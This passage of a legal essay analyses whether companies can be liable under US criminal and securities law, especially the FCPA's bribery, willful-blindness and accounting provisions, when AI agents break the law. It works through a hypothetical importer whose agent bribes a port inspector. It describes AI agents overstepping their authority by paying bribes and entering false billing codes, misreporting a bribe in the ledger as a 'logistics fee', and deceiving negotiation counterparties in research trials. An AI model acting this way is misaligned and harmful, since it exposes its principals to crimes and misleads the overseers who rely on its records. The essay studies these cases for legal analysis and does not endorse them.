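In *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter*, the lawyers Peterson and Nolette (2025) imagine two companies whose AI agents break the law without anyone there knowing. A struggling hospital tells its billing agent to maximize receipts and obey the law, but after some months the agent starts entering false billing codes that raise what the government pays. A trading firm's agent, which learned from an outdated copy of the U.S. Code, places fake orders of a kind that became explicitly illegal after that copy was published. Peterson and Nolette say that the individuals were negligent at worst, which falls short of the guilty state of mind, or scienter, that these crimes require. They also say that constitutional due process prevents courts from imprisoning people for acts they neither knew of nor took part in.

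The companies escape criminal liability for a different reason. Corporate guilt depends on the intent of specific employees, and an AI system has no intent in the usual legal sense. Even if a court treated it as having intent, Peterson and Nolette doubt that anyone could prove what that intent was, because the system's decision process is mostly opaque. They expect prosecutors to use civil claims in the meantime, and they expect jurors' ideas of what it means to act "knowingly" through an AI agent to change with experience.

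Peterson and Nolette's examples favor the companies because nobody in them had any warning. The importer had its test results, so "negligent at worst" understates the fault of whoever read them and released the agent unchanged. This matters less for bribery than one might expect, because even a reckless manager lacks the intent that section 1 requires. I think Peterson and Nolette are right that the ordinary attribution rules leave a gap in version B.

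The Law Commission is more cautious. It notes that its example of false statements to investors assumes that the company "made" the statements its system sent, so the act, as well as the state of mind, may need to be attributed to the company. Before treating a gap in liability as a defect, the Commission would ask whether it defeats the purposes for which the law punishes people, since much harm caused by humans leads to no criminal liability either.

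### Substitutes for a human state of mind

Mihailis Diamantis, a law professor at the University of Iowa, would close the gap by changing what counts as an employee and how courts find corporate intent. *Employed Algorithms* (2023) proposes that the law treat an algorithm as a company's employee when the company controls it and benefits from its work. The logistics agent would easily qualify, so the payment in version B would be an act of the importer's employee. *Corporate Criminal Minds* (2016) argues that jurors should infer a company's intent from its pattern of conduct, much as they infer a person's intent from behavior, without having to find one guilty employee.

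Whether this would convict the importer depends on the pattern of payments, and a single payment of $4,800 isn't a pattern. Suppose the records showed 20 payments to inspectors in a year, all made when the delay was costing more than the bribe and all labeled as handling fees. If a human clerk had made these payments, a jury would have little doubt about their purpose. But the same pattern could arise at a company that wanted bribes and at one that had failed to notice them. The company's response when it found out would be better evidence of its attitude than the payments alone.

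Gervais and Nay start from the idea that legal intent was never a report on what goes on in someone's head. Courts infer it from conduct, and they attribute it to corporations, which have no heads. On this view a court can treat an AI system's behavior as intentional for a specific legal purpose if that helps the law to allocate responsibility properly. They propose five factors:

- how far the system acts on its own initiative
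- whether it keeps pursuing a goal when it meets obstacles
- whether its design leads people to rely on it
- how opaque it is
- how risky the setting is

To show that current systems behave purposefully, researchers gave an agent the task of building a small web server and sabotaged its work in 50 trials. The agent sometimes gave up but never switched to a different goal. In 100 simulated license negotiations, agents invented budget limits that were not in their instructions. The persistence shown in the web-server trials falls far short of a corrupt purpose. The invented budgets are closer to the port example, because the agents deceived a counterparty to get a better deal without being told to.

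The factors would probably support treating the port payment as the importer's own act in a civil case, but they fit criminal law less well. Opacity, for example, is a reason to relieve a claimant who cannot prove intent, but it is not evidence of intent, and a criminal defendant normally gets the benefit of that kind of doubt. Gervais and Nay seem to recognize the problem. They decline to attribute criminal intent to an AI system and turn instead to the recklessness of the people who deploy it and to possible new offenses. That could work for crimes that require only recklessness, but it leaves the bribery gap in version B open.

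*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) proposes a method for finding the responsible humans by examining three features of an AI system after the event. The method uses the system's pursuit of goals as a proxy for intent, its ability to predict outcomes as a proxy for foresight, and its safety design as a proxy for the standard of care. A causal diagram then connects these features to the developers, deployers and users whose choices shaped them. The paper compares this with Roman law, under which a master who gave a slave a fund to trade with was liable for the slave's deals up to the value of the fund, and fully liable for deals the master had ordered.

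The Roman comparison fits payment authority well, but it concerned commercial debts. A court could fairly make the importer bear losses up to the agent's spending limit without deciding that anyone at the company was corrupt. For the port payment, an investigator using Mukherjee and Chang's method would usefully examine the goal that rewarded speed, the limit that capped the amount but did not check the purpose, and the decision to release the agent despite the test results. The innocent-instrument rule already applies if the investigator finds a manager who wanted inspectors paid. If the investigator finds only carelessness, the method provides a substitute for intent but does not prove that anyone intended a bribe.

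The main objection to all these proposals is that an AI system has no mind, so there is no intent to impute. The usual reply is that a corporation has no mind either, yet the Supreme Court accepted in 1909 that it can have intent, quoting a treatise that said a corporation able to level mountains and run railroad cars "can intend to do it". But the railroad's intent came from managers who had that intent themselves. Attributing software's behavior to the importer would create a guilty state of mind that no one had.

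A second reply is that jurors always have to infer intent from conduct. That is true, but a human defendant's conduct is evidence of a mental state that the defendant may or may not have had, and the defense can offer another explanation. Gervais and Nay also address the worry that attribution would in effect make the AI system a legal person. They answer that the software would have no rights or duties and the company would remain responsible. This answers the concern about personhood but does not resolve the problem that no one had the required state of mind.

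The strongest argument for a substitute for human intent is that companies would have a reason to leave the riskiest payments to software if a clerk's payment could convict the company and the same payment by software could not. I find this persuasive as a case for a new offense, which a legislature could define openly, but less so as a reason for courts to find an intent to bribe where no person had one. I am especially wary of the second approach because the public would take a bribery conviction to mean that the company was corrupt.

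The gap in version B may also be short-lived. At the end of the quarter, somebody at the importer reads the exchange with the inspector. If that person reports it and the company removes the agent's power to pay officials, the first payment may go unpunished. But if a manager reads it, sees that the shipment arrived on time and leaves the agent running to get the same result again, a human will have intended the next bribe.

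## Knowledge and willful blindness under the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act

A manager who reads the agent's exchange with the inspector and leaves the agent running knows what the next payment is for. A more cautious manager might guess what the exchange contains and decide not to read it. The FCPA has a rule for people who strongly suspect a bribe and avoid confirming it. When no human at the importer chose to pay, the rule can help a prosecutor, but less than its broad wording suggests.

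### The elements of the offense

The importer is an issuer because it has securities registered in the United States. The U.S. Code's *Prohibited foreign trade practices by issuers* packs the main offense into one very long sentence. A prosecutor must prove that:

- an issuer, or someone such as its officer, employee or agent,
- used the mails or another means of interstate commerce (an element that mostly concerns territorial reach)
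- corruptly
- to further a payment of anything of value, or an offer, promise or authorization of one,
- to a foreign official, or to any other person while knowing that some of it would reach a foreign official,
- in order to influence an official decision, induce a breach of duty or secure an improper advantage,
- and so help the issuer win or keep business.

Courts read the last element broadly, so it may cover a payment to free cargo. In *United States v. Kay* (2004), the Fifth Circuit held that bribes to reduce customs duties and sales taxes can qualify, because lower costs help a company compete. The *Resource Guide* (2020) from the Department of Justice and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which enforce the FCPA, describes a closer case. In 2010, a freight forwarder and six of its oil and gas customers paid more than $235 million to settle charges of bribing customs officials.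 Some of those bribes had secured the release of drilling rigs from customs.

Acting "corruptly" requires wanting the official to misuse the position, but the bribe does not have to succeed or even reach the official. The Department gives the example of a New York real estate broker who promised a middleman a $2.5 million bribe for an official at a sovereign wealth fund and handed over $500,000 of it. The middleman had no connection with the official and kept the money, but the real estate broker was still convicted under the FCPA. Similarly, if a human at the importer in version A had meant the inspector to get a share of the money, the importer would not be helped by the fact that the port broker had invented that share.

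Prosecutors must also prove that an individual acted willfully, though a general awareness that the conduct was unlawful is enough. They must prove corrupt intent against a company, but not willfulness.

### Whether payment authority authorizes a bribe

Authorizing a bribe is an offense even if nobody pays it. This could help a prosecutor, because the humans at the importer made all their decisions before the shipment reached the port. The Department gives the example of an executive who tells others to pay "whoever you need to" in a foreign government to get a contract, and who is guilty without knowing who will receive the money. According to the law firm Gibson Dunn, the FCPA does not define authorization, but its legislative history indicates that authorization can be implied.

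Like the executive's instruction, an agent's $5,000 spending limit does not specify who gets paid. But unlike the instruction, the limit only sets an amount and does not refer to people in government. To present the limit as implied permission to bribe, a prosecutor would need evidence of why the importer chose it, such as a message from a manager asking for $5,000 instead of $500 because "the port people" expect more. Without such evidence, the importer authorized shipping costs, and the agent used that authority for something else.

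### Payments through a broker

In version A the money goes to a broker, so the prosecutor must prove that the defendant knew some of it would reach an official. Under the FCPA, a person knows that a result will follow if they are aware, or firmly believe, that it is substantially certain. They know that a circumstance exists if they are "aware of a high probability of the existence of such circumstance", unless they actually believe that it does not exist. Neither test gives a percentage, and the second closely follows the Model Penal Code, an influential template for American criminal statutes.

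Prosecutors rely on the high-probability rule in cases about middlemen. A defense lawyer could object that the offense concerns money that *will* reach an official, and that this future result must be substantially certain. A prosecutor could reply that the broker's arrangement with the inspector already exists when the company pays, so it is a circumstance rather than a future result. Few courts have examined such arguments. Gibson Dunn reports that case law on liability for third parties is sparse because companies usually settle.

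Congress was targeting what it called the "head-in-the-sand" problem. The committee report refers to managers who ignore signs that "should reasonably alert them" to a probable violation. The statute requires the person to be aware of a high probability of a violation, so a sign that nobody noticed is not enough, even though the report's phrase sounds like a negligence standard.

The Department's list of warning signs includes excessive commissions, vaguely described services, middlemen an official insisted on, and requests for payment to offshore accounts. A person arranging a broker's fee will probably see some of these. In version A, the broker told the agent plainly that the inspector would get a share, but no employee read the message. It is therefore almost no evidence that anyone at the importer knew about the inspector's share, though it is excellent evidence that the broker did.

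### Why the exception for routine government action does not apply

The FCPA exempts some small bribes that speed up an official's ordinary work. The U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade* makes an exception for a "facilitating or expediting payment" made to secure a routine governmental action. The statute's list of such actions includes processing visas, providing police protection, scheduling inspections of goods in transit, and loading and unloading cargo. An AI agent or a busy clerk could easily conclude that releasing a container belongs on that list.

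The $4,800 payment in the port example does not fall under the exception for facilitating payments if the container lacks a required certificate, because the exception covers only acts that involve no discretion. The Justice Department gives the example of a factory, where a small payment to have the power turned on might qualify, but a payment to an inspector to ignore a missing operating permit would not. The $4,800 buys the same kind of favor as the payment to the inspector.

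In one enforcement case, the Justice Department treated payments by two subsidiaries of an Oklahoma company as violations of the Act. One subsidiary paid Argentine customs officials about $166,000, partly to clear equipment that lacked required certifications. The Venezuelan subsidiary paid about $7,000 to move goods that broke local rules and to avoid a full inspection.

Suppose instead that the importer had the certificate and the inspector was just slow. The exception could then apply. The law sets no maximum, but $4,800 would raise doubts because the Department regards a large payment as a sign that the payer wanted more than routine service. Calling a payment "facilitating" doesn't bring it within the exception. A Swiss drilling company recorded payments to its customs agent as "facilitating payments" even though its staff believed they were bribes.

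The importer could also try to prove that the port country's written law allowed the payment. This defense would cover an official fee for faster clearance, but not a customary payment to an inspector, even if nobody there is ever prosecuted for making one.

### The general test for willful blindness

Willful blindness means deliberately avoiding confirmation of a fact one believes is highly probable. The leading federal definition comes from a 2011 Supreme Court patent case, *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A.* Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer owned by Global-Tech, copied a deep fryer made by the French company SEB. It then hired a lawyer to check for patent problems without telling the lawyer about the copying. SEB had a US patent, and the Court had to decide whether Pentalpha knew that the sales it encouraged would infringe it.

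The Court required that a defendant believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. Arner (2011) explains that the Court rejected the lower court's standard of "deliberate indifference to a known risk" but still held that Pentalpha could be liable. Pentalpha had done more than ignore a risk, since it had kept its own lawyer from finding the answer.

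Justice Kennedy dissented, and Rantanen (2011) notes that his dissent suggests that accepting willful blindness in place of knowledge was a new step for the Court. The Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* (2011) observed that the ruling could set the standard for all federal crimes that require knowledge.

The FCPA has its own definition of knowledge. Awareness of a high probability is enough unless the person actually believes otherwise, and the text does not separately require deliberate avoidance. A prosecutor could therefore argue that FCPA defendants get less protection than Pentalpha did. In the best-known FCPA trial on the subject, however, the judge told the jury to look for avoidance as well.

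### How prosecutors used willful blindness against Frederic Bourke

That trial led to the Second Circuit's *USA v. Bourke* (2011), which lawyers usually cite as *United States v. Kozeny*. Frederic Bourke, co-founder of the accessories company Dooney & Bourke, invested in Viktor Kozeny's plan to buy Azerbaijan's state oil company. The government was selling state companies at auctions where bidders used vouchers. Kozeny had agreed to pay officials an "entry fee" of $8 million to $12 million. Officials also demanded two thirds of the vouchers, which would have given them most of the profit without any investment.

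Prosecutors mainly argued that Bourke knew about the bribes. Kozeny's lawyer testified that he had explained the scheme to Bourke on a walk in Baku. The judge also let the jury find that Bourke knew if he had been aware of a high probability of bribery and had "consciously and intentionally avoided confirming that fact". The judge added that negligence was not enough. In 2009 the jury convicted Bourke of conspiring to violate the FCPA and of making false statements to investigators.

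The Second Circuit upheld the conviction and found ample evidence that Bourke had avoided learning about the bribery. He knew that corruption was pervasive in Azerbaijan and that people called Kozeny the "Pirate of Prague". He helped create separate US advisory companies and sat on their boards instead of the main company's. The court thought this let him take part in the investment without learning what the main company was doing. Bourke's lawyer had warned him that he could not look the other way if he thought there might be bribes. Advisers to another potential investor had access to the same people and identified the bribery risk, and that investor stayed out.

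The court considered a recorded phone call from May 1999 the strongest evidence of Bourke's willful blindness. On the call, Bourke asked what an investor should do if somebody at dinner mentioned having paid an official ten million dollars. Kozeny had given up on the deal months before the call, so the court's reliance on it shows that a person's later words can help prove earlier willful blindness.

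The Second Circuit also quoted one of its older decisions, under which circumstances can be so suspicious that failing to ask about them is itself evidence of deliberate avoidance. That is hard to reconcile with the "deliberate actions" that *Global-Tech* requires. The difference matters for AI agents because doing nothing is the easiest way to remain ignorant of what an agent does.

### Design choices that avoid knowledge

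A company decides in advance what its AI agent may pay, which messages employees will see and how long to keep the records. Any of these choices can keep the company from learning about a bribe. Whether a manager who made such a choice was willfully blind depends largely on what the manager suspected and why they made it.

Giving an agent broad authority to make payments in a country with widespread corruption is weak evidence of willful blindness on its own. It resembles Bourke's knowledge of conditions in Azerbaijan, which supported the claim that he suspected bribery but did not show that he avoided confirming it. Many honest companies trade in such countries, and an importer that loses $12,000 a day when a shipment is stuck has an innocent reason to let its agent pay quickly.

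A failure to review messages usually looks like carelessness. Reading 20,000 exchanges at five minutes each would take close to a year of full-time work, which the agent is used to avoid. The Second Circuit has warned against convicting people merely because they "had not tried hard enough to learn the truth". But instead of reading everything, the importer could have used a simple filter to flag every message that mentioned an inspector. A manager who never thought of a filter was careless, and perhaps so was one who rejected it as too expensive. But a manager who saw the filter flag a port payment and then switched the filter off without opening the message has taken the kind of step described in *Global-Tech*.

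Deleting logs is a deliberate act, but companies delete records for many reasons. A company that deletes all its software logs after 30 days to save storage or protect privacy is in a good position. It would be in a much worse one if it cut the period to a day for the port agent alone, a week after the test results arrived. The timing of the deletion also matters because the person must have known, or avoided knowing, at the time of the payment. Deleting the record afterward can't create that knowledge, though it may suggest that someone already had it.

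Ignoring test results fits the doctrine of willful blindness poorly, though it looks like the worst of these choices. Someone who reads that the agent made 2 improper payments in 2,000 tests and does nothing knows about the risk, and their inaction is the "deliberate indifference" that the Court held insufficient. SCOTUSblog's *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A.* lists this as one of the decision's two holdings. The evidence of willful blindness would be stronger if a manager had stopped the tests when they reached port payments, or had told the compliance team that 99.9% of payments were proper while withholding the two failures. Pentalpha did something similar when it asked its lawyer for an opinion and withheld the most important fact.

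An instruction such as "never pay officials" can help the importer more here than under respondeat superior, where it is no defense. Under the FCPA's definition, a manager who actually believed the instruction would work did not know about the bribe, even if the belief was naive. That belief would be hard to defend if the agent had paid officials during the tests despite the same instruction.

Given the limits on collective knowledge, the same person probably has to both suspect the bribery and deliberately avoid confirming it. If a test engineer suspected bribes and an IT administrator deleted logs on the usual schedule, neither was willfully blind, and the importer would have a good argument that it wasn't willfully blind either.

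### Near certainty of a bribe somewhere

The importer can expect 20 improper payments each year, which raises a harder problem. If each of its 20,000 annual payments carries an independent 0.1% risk of being improper, the chance of a year without an improper payment is 0.999^20,000, or about one in 490 million. The chance of at least one passes 50% after 693 payments, which the importer makes in less than two weeks.

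Two failures are too few to establish the rate so precisely. But if we treat every possible rate as equally plausible before the tests, the chance of a year without improper payments, given the results, is still only about one in 1,300. Anyone who understood the results knew, in the ordinary sense of the word, that the agent would make improper payments, even though the chance that any particular payment would be improper was one in a thousand.

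The FCPA's wording favors looking at the particular payment. Under the broker rule, the defendant must know that "all or a portion of such money" will reach an official, and "such money" means the money paid to the broker. A one-in-a-thousand chance that a payment will reach an official is not a high probability.

A prosecutor might try to treat the agent's whole yearly budget as the money at issue, since a portion will almost certainly go to officials. That argument would work against a company that paid one broker a yearly retainer and knew that part of it was for inspectors. But the importer gave its budget to software, which is not a "person" under the statute. The people who received money were thousands of separate payees, nearly all honest.

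Courts are generally reluctant to combine probabilities in this way. In *Aggregation and Law*, Porat and Posner give the example of a plaintiff with two independent claims, each with a 40% chance of being valid. The plaintiff usually loses both, even though the chance that at least one is valid is 64%. Porat and Posner also find many exceptions in private and public law. Their example concerns a court's uncertainty about past facts, whereas the importer's problem is what a manager knew about future ones. But the arithmetic is the same, and a court that won't combine two claims seems unlikely to combine 20,000 payments.

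Kenneth Simons's article *Statistical Knowledge Deconstructed* (2012), which bears on the manager's side of the problem, argues that knowing a particular person will be harmed is ordinarily more culpable than knowing that an activity will harm someone. The owner of a large construction project can predict from statistics that some workers will be seriously injured. Most people would not say that the owner knowingly injured them, and an owner who takes reasonable precautions may not even be negligent. A driver who speeds past a building site knowing that one worker has no room to escape is far more blameworthy.

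The comparison with construction is imperfect because society accepts some accidents in order to have buildings, but has no similar reason to accept bribes in return for faster shipping. Refusing to add up the payments also means that a small trader who makes one payment, and thinks it 80% likely that part will reach an official, has the required knowledge, while the importer, who expects 20 improper payments, does not. If the law's only purpose were to reduce the number of bribes, this would be backward.

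The trader, though, could have prevented a probable bribe by refusing one payment. The importer's manager had no suspicious payment to refuse and could only have improved the controls or withdrawn the agent. Failing to do either may be serious, but it is better described as a breach of a duty to maintain controls than as knowledge of a bribe. The FCPA's accounting provisions impose such a duty on issuers.

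A defendant does not always have to know about a particular payment. An executive who says to pay "whoever you need to" is guilty without knowing who will get the money or when, because the executive wants a bribe to happen. A manager who would gladly remove the 20 improper payments does not want them. But if an engineer offers a fix and the manager refuses it because shipments would then wait for their certificates, the refusal would be evidence that the manager saw the payments as a useful part of the system.

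### What the average hides

The 0.1% figure is an average over all the agent's payments, most of which have nothing to do with officials. The risk of bribery is high for a fee to release a stopped shipment and almost zero for a fuel supplier's invoice. Someone who knows which kind of payment failed in the tests knows much more about the risk than someone who knows only the average.

Suppose only 4 of the 2,000 tests involved a shipment without its certificate, and both improper payments were among those 4. The observed rate for such shipments is 50%, but with so few cases the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 93%, so the results alone don't prove a high probability. Willful blindness, however, depends on what the person believed. A manager who saw that both failures involved missing certificates, and concluded that the agent usually pays a bribe in that situation, could meet the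 first requirement of *Global-Tech* the next time a shipment arrived without one.

A manager who was told "2 out of 2,000" could have opened the two test files in a few minutes. One who didn't may simply have thought the number was small. But if the manager asked the engineers not to describe the two cases, the argument that each payment carried only a one-in-a-thousand risk would be much weaker, because the manager would have relied on an average after deliberately avoiding the details behind it.

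### A developer with the same test results

The developer of the agent's model may have seen the same results, or produced them. It could be even more certain than the importer that the agent will make improper payments. If 500 customers each ran the agent at the importer's volume, the developer would expect about 10,000 such payments a year. But it would usually know much less about any one payment, because it does not know which shipments lack certificates or which brokers work at the port. It also earns roughly the same fee whether or not the agent pays inspectors.

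The developer did not pay the bribe, so a prosecutor would probably have to charge it with aiding and abetting or conspiracy. Aiding and abetting requires that someone else committed a crime, so if no human at the importer had a guilty mind in version B, there may be no FCPA crime for the developer to have aided. Gibson Dunn explains that the helper must also share the criminal intent and act to further the crime. Conspiracy requires an agreement between at least two people, and the inspector is the only person in the bargain with the agent.

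Even if a customer commits a crime, statistical knowledge that some customers will do so is unlikely to make the developer guilty. In *Smith & Wesson Brands v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), the Supreme Court rejected Mexico's claim that US gun manufacturers had aided illegal sales by some dealers. It reasoned that an ordinary merchant is not liable for crimes committed with its goods merely because it knows that some customers will misuse them. A developer that sells a general-purpose agent to all kinds of companies looks much like that merchant.

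The developer's position would be worse if it gave one customer special help. If the importer complained that the agent kept refusing to pay port officials, and the developer retrained it to stop refusing, the developer would know what the change was for and would have taken a specific step to help. The customer usually knows more than the developer, but a developer that scans its customers' traffic for misuse might read the inspector's message months before the importer does. Continuing to provide the service after that would be far more damaging to the developer than any test result, though a prosecutor would still have to prove that the developer intended to help.

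### Versions A and B

The FCPA's knowledge rule fits version A much better than version B. The phrase "while knowing" appears only in the part of the offense about payments to third parties. When money goes straight to an official, as in version B, the statute has no separate knowledge element that proof of high probability could satisfy, and the central issue is whether someone acted corruptly. Willful blindness can show that a manager was effectively aware of payments to inspectors, but the prosecutor must still persuade the jury that the manager wanted those payments to influence the inspectors. Version A also requires a corrupt purpose, but a person who knowingly funds a broker's bribe will struggle to offer an innocent purpose for it.

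The table shows the probable results for the importer, depending on what one of its managers knew before the $4,800 was sent. It does not account for the broker's own guilty mind, which could be grounds for convicting the importer in version A if the broker was legally its agent.

| What the manager knew or did | Version A (broker) | Version B (inspector) |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected nothing | No knowledge | No corrupt purpose |
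| Knew the 0.1% rate and released the agent | Probably no knowledge of this payment | Probably no corrupt purpose |
| Believed the agent usually bribes when a certificate is missing, and switched off the alerts | Strong case for willful blindness | Arguable case for implied authorization |
| Read about an earlier bribe at this port and left the agent running to get the same result | Strong case for knowledge | Strong case for implied authorization |

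Even a strong legal case might not lead to a prosecution. The Department of Justice says it and the Securities and Exchange Commission have pursued small payments only when they were part of a systemic or long-standing scheme. They would probably not pursue a single payment of $4,800, but they might pursue 20 such payments a year labeled "handling fee".

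## Accounting and internal-control rules that need no proof of a bribe

Even if a regulator cannot prove that anyone at the importer meant to bribe the port inspector, it can ask how the company recorded the payment and what checks the payment had to pass. The FCPA's accounting provisions cover both. They apply to all of an issuer's transactions, even those involving no official, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can enforce them in a civil case without proving a corrupt purpose.

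### The two duties

Both duties are in section 78m(b)(2) of title 15, reprinted in *Anti-Bribery and Books & Records Provisions of The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act* (2004). An issuer must keep books, records and accounts that reflect its transactions accurately, fairly and "in reasonable detail". It must also maintain internal accounting controls, which are the checks a company builds into the way it spends and records money. The controls must give "reasonable assurances" that:

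- transactions follow management's general or specific authorization
- the company records them well enough to prepare proper financial statements and keep track of its assets
- nobody gets access to assets without management's authorization
- the company compares its records with its actual assets at reasonable intervals and acts on any differences.

The statute defines both "reasonable detail" and "reasonable assurances" as the level that would satisfy "prudent officials in the conduct of their own affairs". A company may therefore weigh the cost of better records and controls against their benefits, but it may not describe a payment falsely. In their joint guide, the Justice Department and the SEC take the position that mischaracterizing a transaction is never appropriate, and that the books-and-records duty applies to transactions of any amount.

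### Why the SEC does not have to prove intent

*SEC v. World-Wide Coin Investments, Ltd.*, decided by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Georgia in 1983, was the first SEC case under these provisions to go through a full trial. World-Wide, a listed coin dealer that shrank from 40 employees to three, left its vault unguarded and let employees use presigned checks. It wrote more than $1.7 million in checks to its controlling shareholder, the shareholder's other companies or "cash" without adequate paperwork.

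The defendants argued that the SEC had to prove a guilty state of mind. The court disagreed because the books-and-records provision doesn't mention state of mind. It added that an innocent error can also let someone misuse a company's assets, and that requiring proof of intent would make the law extremely difficult to enforce. Congress later supported this reading in 1988, when it amended the statute to require knowledge for criminal liability but left the two civil duties unchanged.

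The importer itself has the duty to keep accurate books, so it does not matter whether a clerk or an AI agent typed the entry. A court also does not need to attribute a human's state of mind to the company, which removes the main obstacle in version B.

### The $4,800 in the importer's ledger

The agent records the payment in the accounts as a logistics fee, reducing cash and increasing logistics expense by $4,800. The amount, date and effect on profit are correct, and only the description is wrong.

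In version B the description is plainly wrong, because the inspector who received the money provided no logistics service. A logistics fee resembles the labels that the Justice Department and the SEC say companies have used to hide bribes, such as "supplier / vendor payments" and "customs intervention" payments.

Version A is less clear because the broker may have done some real work, which would make part of the $4,800 a genuine fee, though not the share meant for the inspector. If the broker invented that share and kept everything, the importer could argue that it paid a broker and recorded a broker's fee. In version C, the money went into the operating budget of the port's decision system. It is doubtful that this counts as bribing a foreign official, but the accounting duty does not depend on that, and recording the payment as a "logistics fee" conceals where the money went.

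The importer could reply that nobody writes a paragraph about each of 20,000 payments and that a two-word category is reasonable detail. That is a good defense if the complaint is that the entry was vague, but a weak one if the complaint is that it was false. The importer could also point to the agent's stored messages, which describe the payment correctly. The Georgia court read "records" to include virtually any information a company keeps in tangible form, such as tape recordings and computer printouts, so the messages may well be records. But the statute also requires accurate accounts, and the people who prepare financial statements work from the ledger.

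If the agent had instead written "payment to port inspector for release of shipment", the entry would have been accurate. The importer would have met the first duty despite paying a bribe, and the SEC would have to rely on the second.

### Whether the payment had management's authorization

Management gave the agent a general authorization to make payments of up to $5,000. If that authorization covered every payment under the limit, the $4,800 was authorized, and the importer can say its controls worked as intended. But this argument would help a prosecutor present the limit as implied permission to bribe. If the authorization covered only genuine shipping costs, the importer is safer from a bribery charge but has to admit that $4,800 left the company without authorization.

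The second reading is more natural, but it does not decide whether the importer is liable. The law requires reasonable assurances, so one unauthorized payment does not prove that the controls were inadequate. The SEC would have to show a weakness in the system.

The clearest weakness is that the importer's agent chose the recipient, approved the payment, sent it and wrote the ledger entry. The Georgia court inferred from the statute that different people should authorize transactions, carry them out, hold the assets and keep the records, so that nobody can both take money and hide it. Comparing the ledger with the bank statement would not reveal the problem, since both show $4,800.

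The $5,000 limit is a real but narrow control. It caps each payment but not the total, so 20,000 payments a year could add up to $100 million without a human approving any of them. It also does not restrict who receives the money. The quarterly review of the agent's messages covers recipients, but only after they have been paid.

A prudent official would want to know what it would cost to prevent the 0.1% of test payments, 2 in 2,000, that were improper. The importer would probably argue that 99.9% is more than reasonable assurance, and it might be if the failures were typing errors rather than bribes. If, as before, 4 in 2,000 payments involve a shipment without its certificate, that makes about 40 a year, and a person could read those exchanges in under four hours in total. Waiting for the reviewer would cost more than the reading, because a held shipment costs the importer $500 an hour.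 If each review took two hours to arrange, the delays would cost about $40,000 a year, which is not much for a company that trusts software with up to $100 million.

The Georgia court accepted that a company need not spend more on controls than they are worth, but thought this defense would probably fail for a company that ignored warnings of serious weaknesses and collapsed as a result. The importer had a warning but did not collapse. The court also acknowledged that the statute sets no specific standard for adequate controls, so informed people can reach opposite conclusions about the same system. The importer's best hope is an expert witness who testifies that a spending limit and a quarterly review are normal for payments of this size.

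### Customs payments that the SEC charged as bad accounting

Con-way, a listed US freight company, controlled Emery Transnational, a shipping firm in Manila. According to the SEC's *Complaint* (2008), Emery made hundreds of small payments between 2000 and 2003, totaling at least $417,000, to Philippine customs and economic-zone officials and to employees of state-owned airlines. About $244,000 went to the customs and economic-zone officials, who let Emery store shipments longer than the rules allowed and reduced its fines. Emery's employees requested cash advances on customs clearance expense reports, cashed the checks and handed over the money. Unlike legitimate customs payments, these had no official receipts. Con-way asked Emery for its net profits and no other financial information.

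The SEC charged Con-way only under the accounting provisions. Con-way paid a $300,000 penalty without admitting or denying the allegations (SEC, 2008).

Con-way's case is close to the importer's in scale. If the agent made 20 improper payments a year, each as large as the one at the port, they would total $96,000. Emery's averaged about $104,000 a year. The missing receipts also suggest a cheap control: the payment system could reject any port charge without an official receipt. That would stop the payment in version B, but it might not stop the one in version A, where the broker can supply an invoice, or version C, where the port's system might issue an official receipt.

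In 2011 the SEC settled a similar case with Ball Corporation, a US packaging company, over payments by its Argentine subsidiary Formametal. Ball paid $300,000, according to the law firm A&O Shearman. Foley & Lardner's *Ball Settles with SEC on Books & Records and Internal Control Charges* reports that invoices described payments to officials as "fees for customs assistance" or simply "fees". Ball's accounting staff had learned that Formametal employees might have made questionable payments before Ball bought the company, and the SEC found that Ball did not do enough about it. The importer got the same kind of warning from its test results and released the agent anyway.

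In both cases, however, people knew what the money was for. The settlements show that the SEC is willing to bring accounting charges without a bribery charge, even over customs payments. The *World-Wide Coin* ruling would also allow a case in which no human knew, but the settlements don't show that the SEC would bring one.

### When an accounting violation becomes a crime

Paragraphs (4) and (5) of the same section limit criminal liability to people who "knowingly circumvent or knowingly fail to implement" a system of accounting controls, or who knowingly falsify a book, record or account. According to the Justice Department, a criminal case also requires willfulness. Prosecutors have six years to bring one, compared with five for bribery under the FCPA.

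A charge of knowing falsification would fail against the importer in version B for the same reason as a bribery charge. The software wrote the false entry, and no human knew it was false. In version A the broker did know, and would be exposed to the charge if the invoice concealed the inspector's share. Prosecutors have charged the US subsidiary of a Swiss freight forwarder with helping its customers violate the books-and-records rules by disguising bribes on its invoices, although the subsidiary was not an issuer.

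The ban on knowingly failing to implement controls may pose a greater legal risk to the people who released the agent. The low risk of any single payment does not help them, because liability depends on whether they knew that controls were missing. Someone who read the test results and added no check on recipients knew this. A prosecutor would still have difficulty, because the importer had implemented a system, though it lacked that check. The SEC's civil charge of knowing failure against Con-way was much easier to support because Con-way had put no controls in place at Emery at all.

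A civil case gives a clearer example of knowledge. The SEC's *Order Instituting Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2026) concerns Key Tronic, a contract manufacturer. Employees at its Minnesota factory recorded raw materials as goods in production to raise the reported profit. They also created "Monster Jobs", which on paper combined valuable parts that could not make any product. A controller told the senior vice president in charge that she was "very uncomfortable" with this. He asked whether they could wind it down over three or four months, and the practice continued. The SEC charged him with a knowing violation, but charged the finance chief only with causing the company's violations. A logistics manager who read the agent's exchange with the inspector and let the agent keep coding such payments as logistics fees would be in much the same position as the vice president.

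### How far "internal accounting controls" reach

The SEC has at times read the controls provision very broadly. After hackers breached the software company SolarWinds, the SEC argued that the company's source code, products and computer systems were "assets", and that weak cybersecurity therefore let people reach them without management's authorization. Financier Worldwide's *The SEC's 'Swiss Army statute'* called this reading of "assets" unprecedented in scope.

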